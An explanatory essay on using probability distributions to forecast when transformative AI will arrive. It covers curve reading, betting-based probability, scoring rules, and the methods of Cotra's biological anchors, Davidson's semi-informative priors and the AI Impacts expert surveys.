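# Probability distributions as the form of forecasts about transformative technology

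## What a distribution says that a single date or story does not

A probability distribution assigns a probability to every possible outcome, and the probabilities add up to 100%. Meteorologists, financial traders and population statisticians publish forecasts in this form. So do researchers who study transformative technology, meaning technology that could change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They ask when such a technology will arrive and how likely it is to end in catastrophe. Much of their recent work is about artificial intelligence (AI).

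The shortest answer to when AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is a date. Elon Musk once forecast AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and AI Forecast Ledger's public scorecard, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), lists that forecast as missed. The date alone doesn't show whether 2027 would have astonished Musk or whether 2025 was the middle of a wide range.

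A scenario is one detailed, internally consistent story of how the future might go. *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, follows AI from clumsy assistants in mid-2025 to superhuman ability in 2027. Readers can see how one event leads to another and check the early chapters against the news. But every added detail makes the whole story less likely. A story with ten independent events, each 80% likely, has about a one-in-nine chance of coming true in full.

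A distribution covers all the possible dates at once. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI would reach the top-expert standard before 2028, assuming no deliberate slowdown. Its headline put the "intelligence explosion" in 2027 and left out the chance, at least 35%, that AI would not reach that standard before 2028.

### Reading the curve

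Forecasters commonly draw a distribution over dates as either a density curve or a cumulative curve. On a density curve, the area under the curve over any period is the probability that the event happens in that period. A cumulative curve adds up that area from the left, so its height at each date is the probability that the event has happened by then. Percentiles can be read from the cumulative curve. For example, the 10th percentile is the date by which the forecaster sees a 10% chance of arrival.

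Forecasters commonly use three dates to summarize a distribution. The median, or 50th percentile, has half the probability on each side. The mode is the single most likely date, where the density curve peaks, and the mean is the probability-weighted average date. All three coincide on a symmetrical bell curve. Distributions of waiting times are usually skewed, because nothing can arrive before today while a delay can last decades. The long stretch of unlikely late dates is called the tail.

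Forecasters often describe a waiting time with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. Errors then multiply instead of adding. Suppose the median wait is 4 years and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 1. One standard deviation is then a factor of e, about 2.72, so roughly two-thirds of the probability lies between 4 ÷ 2.72 and 4 × 2.72 years, or between 1.5 and 10.9. The other landmarks follow:

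- The mode is 4 ÷ e, or about 1.5 years.
- The mean is 4 × √e, or about 6.6 years.
- The 90th percentile is 4 × e^1.28, or about 14 years.

A forecaster with this distribution could truthfully tell a journalist 1.5 years (the mode), 4 years (the median) or 6.6 years (the mean). Anyone who compared the mode from one interview with the median from the next would report a delay of two and a half years, although the forecaster had not changed their mind. (For *AI 2027*, 2027 was the modal year, and Kokotajlo and colleagues had somewhat later medians.) The first four years hold 8%, 16%, 14% and 11% of the probability, so the odds against even the most likely year are about five to one. The chance that the event happens by the mean date is 69%, because a small chance of a very long wait pulls the mean above the median.

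A distribution can also give some probability to the event never happening. If the same forecaster gives 10% to "never" and spreads the other 90% over the lognormal curve, the cumulative curve levels off at 90%. The median is then about 4.6 years, where the original curve reaches 55.6% (50 ÷ 90).

| | Certain to arrive | 10% for "never" |
|---|---|---|
| Chance within 2 years | 24% | 22% |
| Mode | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |
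| Median | 4.0 years | 4.6 years |
| 80th percentile | 9.3 years | 13.6 years |
| 90th percentile | 14.4 years | not reached |
| Mean | 6.6 years | infinite |

The median hardly moves, but the late percentiles move a lot. The probability of "never" also grows as time passes without an arrival. After four years without one, 45 of the original 100 percentage points remain for later dates and 10 for "never", so the probability of "never" is 10 ÷ 55, or 18%. After ten years, it is 38%. These figures come from dropping the outcomes that the evidence has ruled out and rescaling the rest to 100%, a rule philosophers call conditioning.

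A summary that gives only a median arrival date can leave out the chance that the technology doesn't arrive in the period considered. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AI experts gave a median probability of 80% that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The institute defines AGI as AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Assuming that agreement comes before 2100, the median expert gives it a 25% chance of happening by 2039, 50% by 2050, and 75% by 2065. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen before 2100 lowers the chance by 2050 to about 40% (0.8 × 50%) and moves the overall median to between 2050 and 2065. This calculation is rough because the median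 expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.

### What the probability of a single event means

A probability that AI will match top experts before 2028 describes a degree of belief, because we can't rerun the century many times and count how often it happens. Philosophers have long used betting to explain what a degree of belief is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* sets out the analysis that the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti made classic. Your degree of belief in an event is p if p is the price at which you would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 30% belief that AI will match top experts before 2028 therefore means that you consider 30 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays one dollar if it does. You have to be willing to take either side because otherwise you could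 name too low a price as a buyer or too high a price as a seller.

Betting also gives a reason for probabilities to add up to 100%. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a person believes a statement to degree 0.51 and its denial to degree 0.51. A bookmaker sells that person a ticket on each for a total of $1.02. Exactly one ticket pays out $1, so the person loses two cents whether or not the statement is true. Philosophers call such a sure loss a Dutch book. A forecaster whose probabilities for "before 2030", "2030 or later" and "never" add up to 110% can be made to lose in the same way. Nobody can make a Dutch book against a person whose beliefs obey the rules of probability.

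Betting odds are a poor measure of belief about some events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man in Britain who, during the solar eclipse of August 1999, placed a bet that would have paid a million pounds if the world ended. We can infer little about his beliefs from the odds he accepted, since he could never have spent the money. Forecasts of human extinction have the same problem. A common solution is to ask people what price they consider fair, whether or not they would place the bet, but this loses the discipline of having real money at stake. People may also be willing to buy a bet at one price but sell it only at a higher one, which suggests a range of probabilities instead of a single number.

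A fair price of 50 cents can come from two kinds of uncertainty. A ticket that pays $1 if a coin lands heads is worth 50 cents if the coin is ordinary. It is also worth 50 cents if the coin is a trick coin with either two heads or two tails and nobody knows which. But a ticket that pays $1 for ten heads in a row is worth about a tenth of a cent for the ordinary coin and still 50 cents for the trick coin. One toss of the trick coin reveals how every later toss will land, while even a thousand tosses of the ordinary coin don't help predict the next. Uncertainty from randomness in the thing itself, as with the ordinary coin, is called aleatoric, and uncertainty from lack of knowledge, as with the trick coin, is called epistemic.

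Much of the uncertainty about AI's arrival seems epistemic. Whether present training methods can reach expert level may already be settled, but researchers do not know the answer. Whether a war will cut off the supply of chips is closer to a matter of chance. A forecaster's doubts about their own model are also epistemic. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) forecasts when an AI coder will be good enough that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. A simulation gave a 70% probability that this would happen by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, thought those figures were too confident and lowered them to 60% and 80%. More runs could not have removed his doubt, because it was about the simulation itself.

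### Calibration and scores

The betting rules allow a person to give an absurd claim 99.9% and still avoid every Dutch book, so long as they give its denial 0.1%. Probabilities therefore also have to be checked against the world, usually by testing calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. Events given 20% should happen about 20% of the time. For ranges, *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (Raftery, 2014) gives a similar test, in which 80% intervals should contain the truth 80% of the time on average. It also cites weather experiments in which calibrated probabilities improved people's decisions and increased their trust in the forecast.

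Calibration is easy to achieve without knowing much. If half of a set of events happen, a forecaster who answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* give a stronger objection from the philosopher James Joyce, that one person can be better calibrated than another who gives higher probabilities to every truth and lower ones to every falsehood. Suppose one event happens and a second does not. Forecasts of 50% for both are perfectly calibrated, while forecasts of 60% for the first and 40% for the second are closer to the truth but less well calibrated.

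Scoring rules reward knowledge as well as calibration. The Brier score, from a 1950 paper by the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Brier's original version ranged from 0 to 2, as *Classifier Calibration* (2021) points out, and many people now use the name for half that score. The logarithmic score is −ln p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The same forecast scores −ln 0.7 = 0.36 if the event happens and −ln 0.3 = 1.20 if it does not.

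Both are strictly proper scoring rules, so forecasters expect their best score only when they report exactly what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes 70%. Reporting 70% gives an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 90% gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse. If the penalty were instead the plain distance between p and y, reporting 70% would give an average penalty of 0.42 and reporting 100% only 0.30, so exaggerating would improve the expected score. Marking forecasts simply right or wrong has a different weakness. As *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains, that method considers only which side of 50% a forecast falls on, so it treats 51% and 99% alike.

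Three imaginary forecasters give probabilities for the same 100 events, 50 of which happen. Anna says 50% every time, and her average Brier score is 0.25. Boris sorts the events into two groups of 50. He gives 80% to one group, in which 40 events happen, and 20% to the other, in which 10 happen. He is as well calibrated as Anna, but his score is better, at 0.16. Clara sorts the events exactly as Boris does but says 100% and 0%, and she scores 0.20. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) describes how a score splits into a calibration part and a refinement part, which measures how well the forecaster has sorted the events. Boris and Clara both have 0.16 for refinement, and Clara's overconfidence adds 0.04 for calibration.

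Clara beats Anna on the Brier score but comes last on the logarithmic score, where she gets an infinite penalty for giving zero probability to 20 things that happened. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so organizers have to choose a rule that suits their purpose. They mention two large public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open, which uses the Brier score, and Metaculus, which uses the logarithmic score. The choice is even harder for very small probabilities, because it may take decades of outcomes to tell whether one in a thousand or one in a million was the better forecast.

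One argument for the logarithmic score is that its total is easy to interpret. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that, if events are independent, adding up a forecaster's logarithmic scores amounts to multiplying the probabilities they gave to everything that happened. Forecasts of 70% and 50% for two events that both happen give 0.35, and −ln 0.35 is the sum of the two scores. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) adds that it is the only strictly proper score that is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome. Locality is a drawback when forecasting dates, though, because a forecaster whose curve peaked one year off gets no credit for the near miss.

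Meteorologists often prefer the continuous ranked probability score, which does give that credit. It adds up the Brier score for "has it happened by this date?" over every date. For a forecast of a single date, the score is the error in years. If the 4-year lognormal curve from earlier is correct, its expected score is 3.4 years, while the best single date, the median, has an expected score of 4.5 years. The difference is the added penalty for naming only a date. The score requires a finite mean, so a forecaster who assigns some probability to "never" must cut off the calendar at some date, such as 2100.

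Judges can't learn much from any of these scores about one forecast of one arrival, so they have to look at the forecaster's record on other questions. Epistemic uncertainty makes that record harder to interpret, because a single mistake can spoil many answers at once. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Most groups had expected slower progress than occurred, especially superforecasters (people with top records in tournaments of mostly short-range questions). Company leaders had expected slightly faster progress than occurred. Errors in the same direction look like one misjudgment of pace repeated across many questions, so a hundred scored AI forecasts may amount to far fewer than a hundred independent tests.

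### Decisions that turn on the tail

To choose between actions, decision theorists multiply the loss from each outcome by its probability in the distribution, add up the results for each action, and pick the action with the smallest total. Suppose preparing for expert-level AI costs $10 million, and being caught unprepared by an arrival within two years would cost $100 million. Under the 4-year lognormal curve, the chance of arrival within two years is 24%. Doing nothing therefore has an expected loss of $24 million, so preparing is the better choice even though the median arrival is four years away. If a second forecaster has the same median but a log standard deviation of 0.3, the chance of arrival within two years falls to 1% and the expected loss to $1 million, so waiting is the better choice despite the identical median.

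When one error is worse than the other, the difference can also determine which percentile to use. Raftery describes how his statistics department at the University of Washington decided how many funded places to offer graduate students. If it made too few offers, it would lose teaching posts to other departments, and if it made too many, some students would have no funding. In his simulation, the two errors were equally likely at 20 offers. The chair made 23, which left about a one-in-three chance of losing posts. Raftery later worked out that this choice makes sense if losing a post is twice as bad as having to find money for an extra student, although nobody in the department had ever quantified the comparison. The department funded everyone who accepted and kept using the method.

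People can use the tail of a distribution even when they cannot agree on how to weigh the losses. The International Whaling Commission sets quotas for the Inuit hunt of bowhead whales, so it needs to know how many whales hunters can take without shrinking the population. Until 1991, its scientists ran a population model with low, central and high inputs and treated the spread of results as a rough range. That year the commission's scientific committee rejected the practice because the scenarios had no probabilities attached and could make a decision look safer than it was. Raftery and his colleagues then built a full distribution from a well-understood model of births and deaths, a kind of model that AI forecasters do not have. The committee could not agree on how to weigh the value of a whale against the needs of an Inuit community, so it never calculated an expected loss. It recommended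 the 5th percentile as the ceiling for the quota, and the commission set the quota slightly below that. Policymakers paid little attention to the median once the 5th percentile was settled. Over the next ten years, the hunt continued and the whale population grew substantially.

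## Biological anchors and the count of past failures: two early ways to build a distribution

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, released a draft report with a probability distribution for when AI would arrive, based on estimates of how much computation it would take. Her colleague Tom Davidson published another in 2021, based on little more than the number of years people had tried and failed to build it.

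### Six guesses at the computation

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", a single model whose copies would together count as transformative technology. She pictured world economic growth rising from about 3% a year to about 30%. She had to estimate how many arithmetic operations the training would take with 2020 algorithms, and then when someone could pay for that many.

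Nobody had trained such a model, so Cotra looked to biology for the number of operations. She estimated that the human brain performs roughly 10^15 operations per second. Over a billion seconds, or about 32 years, that comes to 10^24 operations, the starting point for her "lifetime" hypothesis. She then multiplied it by a thousand, partly because AI models learn from far more data than people do. The language model GPT-3, for example, had trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading.

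At the other extreme, she estimated the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons. She assumed 10^21 worm-sized animals alive at any time, each performing 10^4 operations per second for 10^16 seconds, which gives a total of 10^41 operations.

Three more hypotheses start from a neural network that performs about ten times as many operations per second as the brain. The computation needed to train it is the product of the number of operations per second of experience, the seconds of experience in each data point, and the number of data points. Cotra estimated the number of data points from the size of the network, using trends in existing models. The seconds per data point, which she called the horizon length, were her biggest source of uncertainty. The horizon length is roughly how long a model must act before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. It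 is about a second for predicting the next word but could be years for learning a profession. Cotra split the range into short horizons (up to 17 minutes), medium horizons (up to 12 days) and long horizons (up to 32 years).

Her sixth hypothesis assumes a long horizon and far fewer adjustable numbers, one for each of the 750 million bytes in the human genome.

| Hypothesis | Median operations needed, with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
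|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these is enough | – | 10% |

The lifetime median is ten times higher than the calculation above suggests because Cotra adjusted for the fact that no one had yet built a transformative model. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, had used about 10^23 operations. She reasoned that if that were enough for a transformative model, some company would already have one. She therefore removed all probability below 10^23 and some of the probability between 10^23 and 10^27. This removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution and 10% of the short-horizon one, and she lowered her confidence in the lifetime hypothesis accordingly.

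Cotra chose the weights by judgment, partly from the top down. She gave a 90% chance that evolution's computation or less would be enough, and an 80% chance that the long-horizon amount or less would be. She assigned 65% to the four hypotheses that required less computation, which left 15% for the long horizon. She gave "none of these" 10%, but thought a reasonable person could give it 25%.

### Mixing the hypotheses

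The weights combine the separate distributions into one, which statisticians call a mixture. The chance that a given amount of computation is enough is the sum of each hypothesis's weight times the chance that the amount is enough under that hypothesis. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the computation affordable in some year has a 95% chance of being enough under the lifetime hypothesis, 80% under the short horizon, 60% under the genome, 50% under the medium horizon, 15% under the long horizon and 2% under evolution. The mixture then gives 4.75 + 16 + 6 + 15 + 2.25 + 0.2, or about 44%. Moving ten percentage points of weight from the medium horizon to the short one would raise the total by only three points.

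The economist David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* records his main criticism, which concerned Cotra's "ecumenical" approach. Another way to combine two distributions for the same quantity is to multiply the curves and rescale the result, treating each as separate evidence. For example, two bell curves for the exponent might be centered on 31 and 37, each with a standard deviation of 3. An equal mixture of them has a center of 34 and a standard deviation of 4.2, while multiplying them gives the same center but a standard deviation of only 2.1.

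Multiplying distributions makes sense when they come from independent measurements of the same quantity. Cotra's hypotheses compete with each other, and each weight is her probability that the true minimum follows that hypothesis. Multiplying their distributions can put most of the probability halfway between them, on values that are unlikely under every hypothesis. A mixture is the better choice here, although its weights rest only on Cotra's judgment.

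### From operations to dates

Cotra expected the largest training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion. At 4 × 10^17 operations per dollar, that would buy 4 × 10^26. She then projected three trends:

- Spending would double every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She based this ceiling on efforts such as the Manhattan Project.
- The price of computation would halve every two and a half years and level off after roughly a millionfold improvement.
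- Better algorithms would halve the operations needed every two to three and a half years, depending on the hypothesis. The total improvement by 2100 would be between a hundredfold and a hundred-thousandfold.

The medium-horizon hypothesis shows how these trends produce a date. If the requirement halves every two years from 2020, it falls from 3 × 10^34 to about 5 × 10^33 by 2025. That is still 13 million times what the largest run could supply. Together the three trends shrink the gap by a factor of 2.6 a year (1.41 × 1.32 × 1.41), so it closes after 17 years, in 2042. Cotra's full model gives a later date because her trends flatten as they approach their limits.

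*Grokking bioanchors*, an explainer from the AI trends research organization Epoch AI, gives Cotra's probability of transformative AI as about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052. Cotra assumed that if none of the hypotheses was enough, transformative AI would not arrive this century, so the cumulative curve could never pass 90%.

These figures imply an average increase of about 2 percentage points a year from 2030 to 2050, and 0.6 points a year from 2050 to 2100. Part of that drop occurs because less probability remains after 2050. To remove this effect, statisticians use the hazard rate, the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened already. Cotra's figures give an average hazard rate of about 2.7% a year in the earlier period and 1.7% in the later one. The hazard rate falls because she assumes that spending, prices and algorithms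 all approach limits.

The technology may arrive earlier or later than the date when the computation becomes affordable. Cotra thought her model overstated the probability of arrival by early dates, because regulation or a shortage of data could cause delays. She thought it understated the probability of arrival by later dates, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then. She guessed that these errors roughly canceled near the middle of the distribution, and she rounded the median to 2050. She considered medians from 2040 to 2080 plausible.

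### Cotra's revision in 2022

Two years later Cotra moved her median to 2040, giving about 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. In 2020 she had given 15% by 2036, so her odds for that date tripled, from 0.18 to 0.54.

The first reason she listed was a lower bar for "transformative". She had imagined a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research, but she now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, since the resulting systems could soon automate the rest. Programming also offers plentiful data and quick feedback, so short horizons looked more plausible. She gave explicit weight to the possibility that a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain would be enough. She also found that she had underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computation a dollar could buy in 2020.

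Other reasons were that larger models had kept improving and that scores on some benchmarks had risen faster than forecasters predicted. Cotra did not think she could make all this precise. She called her numbers volatile and described pressure against a large revision, which would make her earlier work look worse, and pressure toward earlier dates, because most of her social circle already expected AI soon.

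Readers who checked the new figures for consistency found that going from 35% in 2036 to 50% in 2040 implies a hazard rate of about 6% a year, but going from there to 60% in 2050 implies only 2%. One asked how Cotra could be so sure that progress would slow around 2040 in particular. Cotra replied that spending was growing fast from a low base and could not keep doing so, though she agreed that more reflection would probably shift the numbers. The objection still seems right, because someone unsure when the fast growth in spending will end should spread the slowdown over many years, which gives a smoother curve.

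### Which inputs proved wrong

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method. He expected researchers to find a new approach to AI well before 2050 that would make comparisons with brains irrelevant. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors*, on Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky had offered an even bet on 2030, though not entirely seriously. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, conceded most of the weaknesses critics had raised, but in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* he defended the method as a way to set limits on the date of transformative AI. Training one enormous model is a brute-force route, so a cleverer route would presumably get there sooner.

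No new approach of that kind had displaced large neural networks when Alexander returned to the subject in 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Progress had come from more computation and better algorithms, as Cotra assumed, yet her median looked about twenty years too late. Alexander used a comparison that John Crox had made in 2025 with Epoch AI's data, and traced most of the error to her estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra had been close on spending and hardware prices, but she had expected algorithms to improve by around 30% a year, and they had become about three times as efficient each year. Computation adjusted for better algorithms grew by a factor of 10.7 a year. Alexander puts the expected factor at 3.6, and Cotra's inputs for the years after 2025 give only 2.6.

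*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a separate estimate close to Crox's. It relates training compute to the length of the tasks models can complete, within two model families, and infers algorithmic progress of about 3.5 times a year.

Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could not optimize directly for a task that nobody had yet done. She also warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Even the study's unadjusted rate of improvement, about 1.7 times a year, would have been too low. Alexander thinks this is because algorithms improve much faster on hard problems than on easy ones, and matching the 2012 system had become easy.

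The correction is large enough to account for nearly the whole error. In the medium-horizon example, threefold yearly progress since 2020 reduces the gap in 2025 from 13 million to about 300,000. Growth of 10.7 times a year then closes it in 2030. This ignores Cotra's limit of a thousandfold improvement in algorithms, which threefold yearly progress would reach in just over six years. Crox also got 2030 when he put the new figures into Davidson's 2023 model, which extended Cotra's work to include AI speeding up AI research. That model's median was 2043 with the old inputs.

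The anchors mattered less, though they had attracted much of the criticism. Alexander reports that keeping only the brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. He was unsure whether this came from good design or luck.

The blogger Nostalgebraist had come closer to the real problem. He argued that the model depended on one or two numbers, chiefly the continued fall in hardware prices, and mentioned the thin evidence on algorithms only in passing. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, pointed out that Cotra gave core inputs such as the rate of algorithmic progress single values instead of distributions. Her mixture spread the computation needed over more than a dozen powers of ten, which made the forecast look very cautious, but it included almost no uncertainty about how quickly that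 requirement would be met. Including that uncertainty would probably have raised her 8% probability of arrival before 2030. Later forecasters have included it by drawing the growth rates at random in simulations.

### Laplace's rule

Davidson's method needs no estimate of computation. It begins with a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, p, and suppose that before any trials every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Averaging this over all values of p gives

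∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1).

By the same reasoning, the chance of n + m failures in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second result by the first gives the chance that n failures will be followed by m more:

P(no success in the next m trials) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

AI researchers usually date their field from a workshop in 1956, so by the end of 2026 it will be 70 years old. If AGI has not arrived by then, the chance of another ten years without it is 71/81, or 87.7%, so the chance that it arrives by the end of 2036 is about 12%.

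With m = 1, the formula gives a hazard rate of 1/(n + 2), which is 1.4% a year after 70 failures and 0.7% after 140. The rate falls because each failure is evidence that p is small. If we knew p, the rate would stay constant. After 70 failures the median wait is another 71 years, and each further failure moves the median date two years later. The mean wait is infinite.

### Davidson's changes

Laplace's rule gives a reasonable-looking answer after 70 years but an absurd one at the start. Someone applying it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson considered this far too optimistic, and in Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (Open Philanthropy has since taken the name Coefficient Giving) he made the chance of success on the first trial an input. If that chance is f, the formula becomes

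P(no success in the next m trials) = (1/f − 1 + n)/(1/f − 1 + n + m).

Setting f to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule. Davidson chose f using common sense and comparisons with other ambitious goals, such as proving famous mathematical conjectures. When each trial was a calendar year, his central value was 1/300, with a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. The table shows the chance of success in the next ten years after different numbers of failures.

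| Failed years so far | f = 1/2 (Laplace) | f = 1/100 | f = 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 9.2% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 48% | 8.4% | 3.1% |
| 70 | 12% | 5.6% | 2.6% |
| 80 | 11% | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| 140 | 7% | 4.0% | 2.2% |

A forecast that starts with a low chance of success on the first trial changes less as failures accumulate. Ten failures give a lot of information to somebody who expected success almost at once, but very little to somebody who expected to wait centuries.

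Some readers defended Laplace's rule. One noted that if AGI does not arrive before 2028, the rule gives about a 10% chance that it arrives in the eight years to 2036, which is not far from Davidson's own answer. Davidson replied that the rule's early predictions had already discredited it. In an example adapted from his, suppose someone in 1956 assigns a 20% probability to AGI being impossible and 80% to Laplace's rule. Under the rule, the chance of 70 straight failures is only 1/71, so after 70 failures the probability that AGI is impossible rises to 95%. With f = 1/100 in place of Laplace's rule, it rises only to 30%.

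Davidson also changed what counts as a trial. After 70 years of failure, the length of each trial makes little difference. The chance of success in the next ten years is 11% if each trial is a decade and 12.5% if each is a day. But research effort has not been constant, and a count of calendar years doesn't reflect this. If yearly effort doubles every ten years, the next decade will contain about as much work as all the earlier ones combined. Davidson therefore also defined trials by the amount of research done and by growth in the computation used to develop AI.

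In 2020, Laplace's rule gave about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson's central estimate of the chance of success on the first trial lowered this to 4% when each calendar year counted as a trial. The figure rose to 8% when trials were defined by research effort, and to 15% when they were defined by computation. His most aggressive inputs, including a start date of 2000 for serious attempts, gave 12%, 25% and 28% respectively. A later start date raises the estimate because it leaves fewer past failures to count against success. The input that controls how quickly failures lower the estimate made less difference. Davidson's overall estimate was about 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%.

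### What a count of failures leaves out

A constant chance of success each year seems a poor description of research, which builds on earlier results. In the discussion of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a reader objected to this assumption and to the idea of a "first trial". The reply was that Davidson relaxes the assumption in extensions of his model and finds that it matters little. This answers the technical point, but the result still depends mostly on the first-trial chance, which is chosen by comparing AGI with past projects.

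A larger weakness is that the method uses no evidence except whether AGI has arrived. With calendar years and f = 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 4.2% at the end of 2020 to 2.6% at the end of 2026, if AGI has still not arrived by then. In those six years AI went from writing passable paragraphs to proving famous conjectures, but the method counts them only as six failures. Davidson described his results as one perspective to combine with others. A few percent per decade may be a defensible starting point for someone who knows nothing else, but by 2026 the evidence about AI itself should carry much more weight than that starting point.

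One of Davidson's outside reviewers thought a single probability was the wrong kind of answer because it does not show how much of the uncertainty is epistemic. Davidson had averaged many candidate distributions into one. The reviewer preferred to keep them all and choose the action with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the amount lost by not choosing the best action.

Davidson answered with a small example. Investing in AI safety has a payoff of 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not investing has a payoff of 1 either way. Of five equally weighted distributions, four put AGI far away and one puts it near. Not investing is better under the averaged forecast, with an average payoff of 1 against 0.6 for investing. But investing is better under the reviewer's rule, because its worst regret is 1, against 2 for not investing. Davidson accepted that averaging is appropriate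 only for people who want to maximize the average payoff, and said he had started with the simplest version of the analysis.

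## Surveys and panels: turning many experts' answers into one curve

Cotra and Davidson each built a distribution from a model and adjusted it by judgment. Other researchers survey hundreds or thousands of people. They have to choose which questions to ask, how to fit a full probability curve to each person's few answers, and how to combine the curves. Some of these choices shift the result by decades, and others hardly affect it.

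### Three points from each researcher

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts led the Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round. The researchers emailed everyone they could find who had published at any of six leading AI venues the year before. They offered $50 for taking part and received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses, a rate of 15%.

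People who ignore a survey may think differently from people who answer it. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, to avoid disproportionately attracting researchers who worry about AI. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods reports that researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate. They also expected human-level AI about 11 years sooner than the others, so a more representative sample would probably have given a somewhat earlier date.

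The main timing question concerned "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were told to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Half of them, chosen at random, estimated how many years it would take for the probability of arrival to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the probability of arrival within 10, 20 and 40 years.

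Either way, each person supplied three points on a cumulative curve. Grace and colleagues filled in the rest by fitting a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for waiting times that has two adjustable numbers. In the group that named years, the median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. A gamma curve that matches the first two points gives 88% within 50 years, close to the stated 90%.

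The researchers then averaged the curves. The pooled chance of arrival by 2040, for example, is the mean of the respondents' chances for 2040. In the 2023 survey, the pooled curve reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. The 50% date had been 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. It therefore moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, and 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

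A curve with two adjustable numbers usually cannot pass through three points. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that some of the gamma fits were very poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance of arrival within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, cutting the chance of later or no arrival from 10% to 0.02%. The fitting rule allowed this because it penalised a miss from 90% to 99.98% no more than a miss from 50% to 60%. Adamczewski refitted the answers with flexible curves that pass through all three points. The pooled result barely changed, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

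### Similar questions, answers decades apart

The pooled 50% date was 17 years away for people who named years and 34 years away for people who gave probabilities, though random assignment should have made the two groups' curves nearly the same. The raw answers also conflict. The median respondent asked to name a year said the chance would reach 50% in 20 years, while the median respondent asked for the chance within 20 years said 30%.

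One possible cause is that people take the periods in a question as a hint about which answers are sensible. Someone who sees "40 years" may assume that the question's author considers that a reasonable wait. Grace and colleagues did not know which version was more accurate, so they weighted them equally. The published 2047 is a compromise between about 2040 and about 2057.

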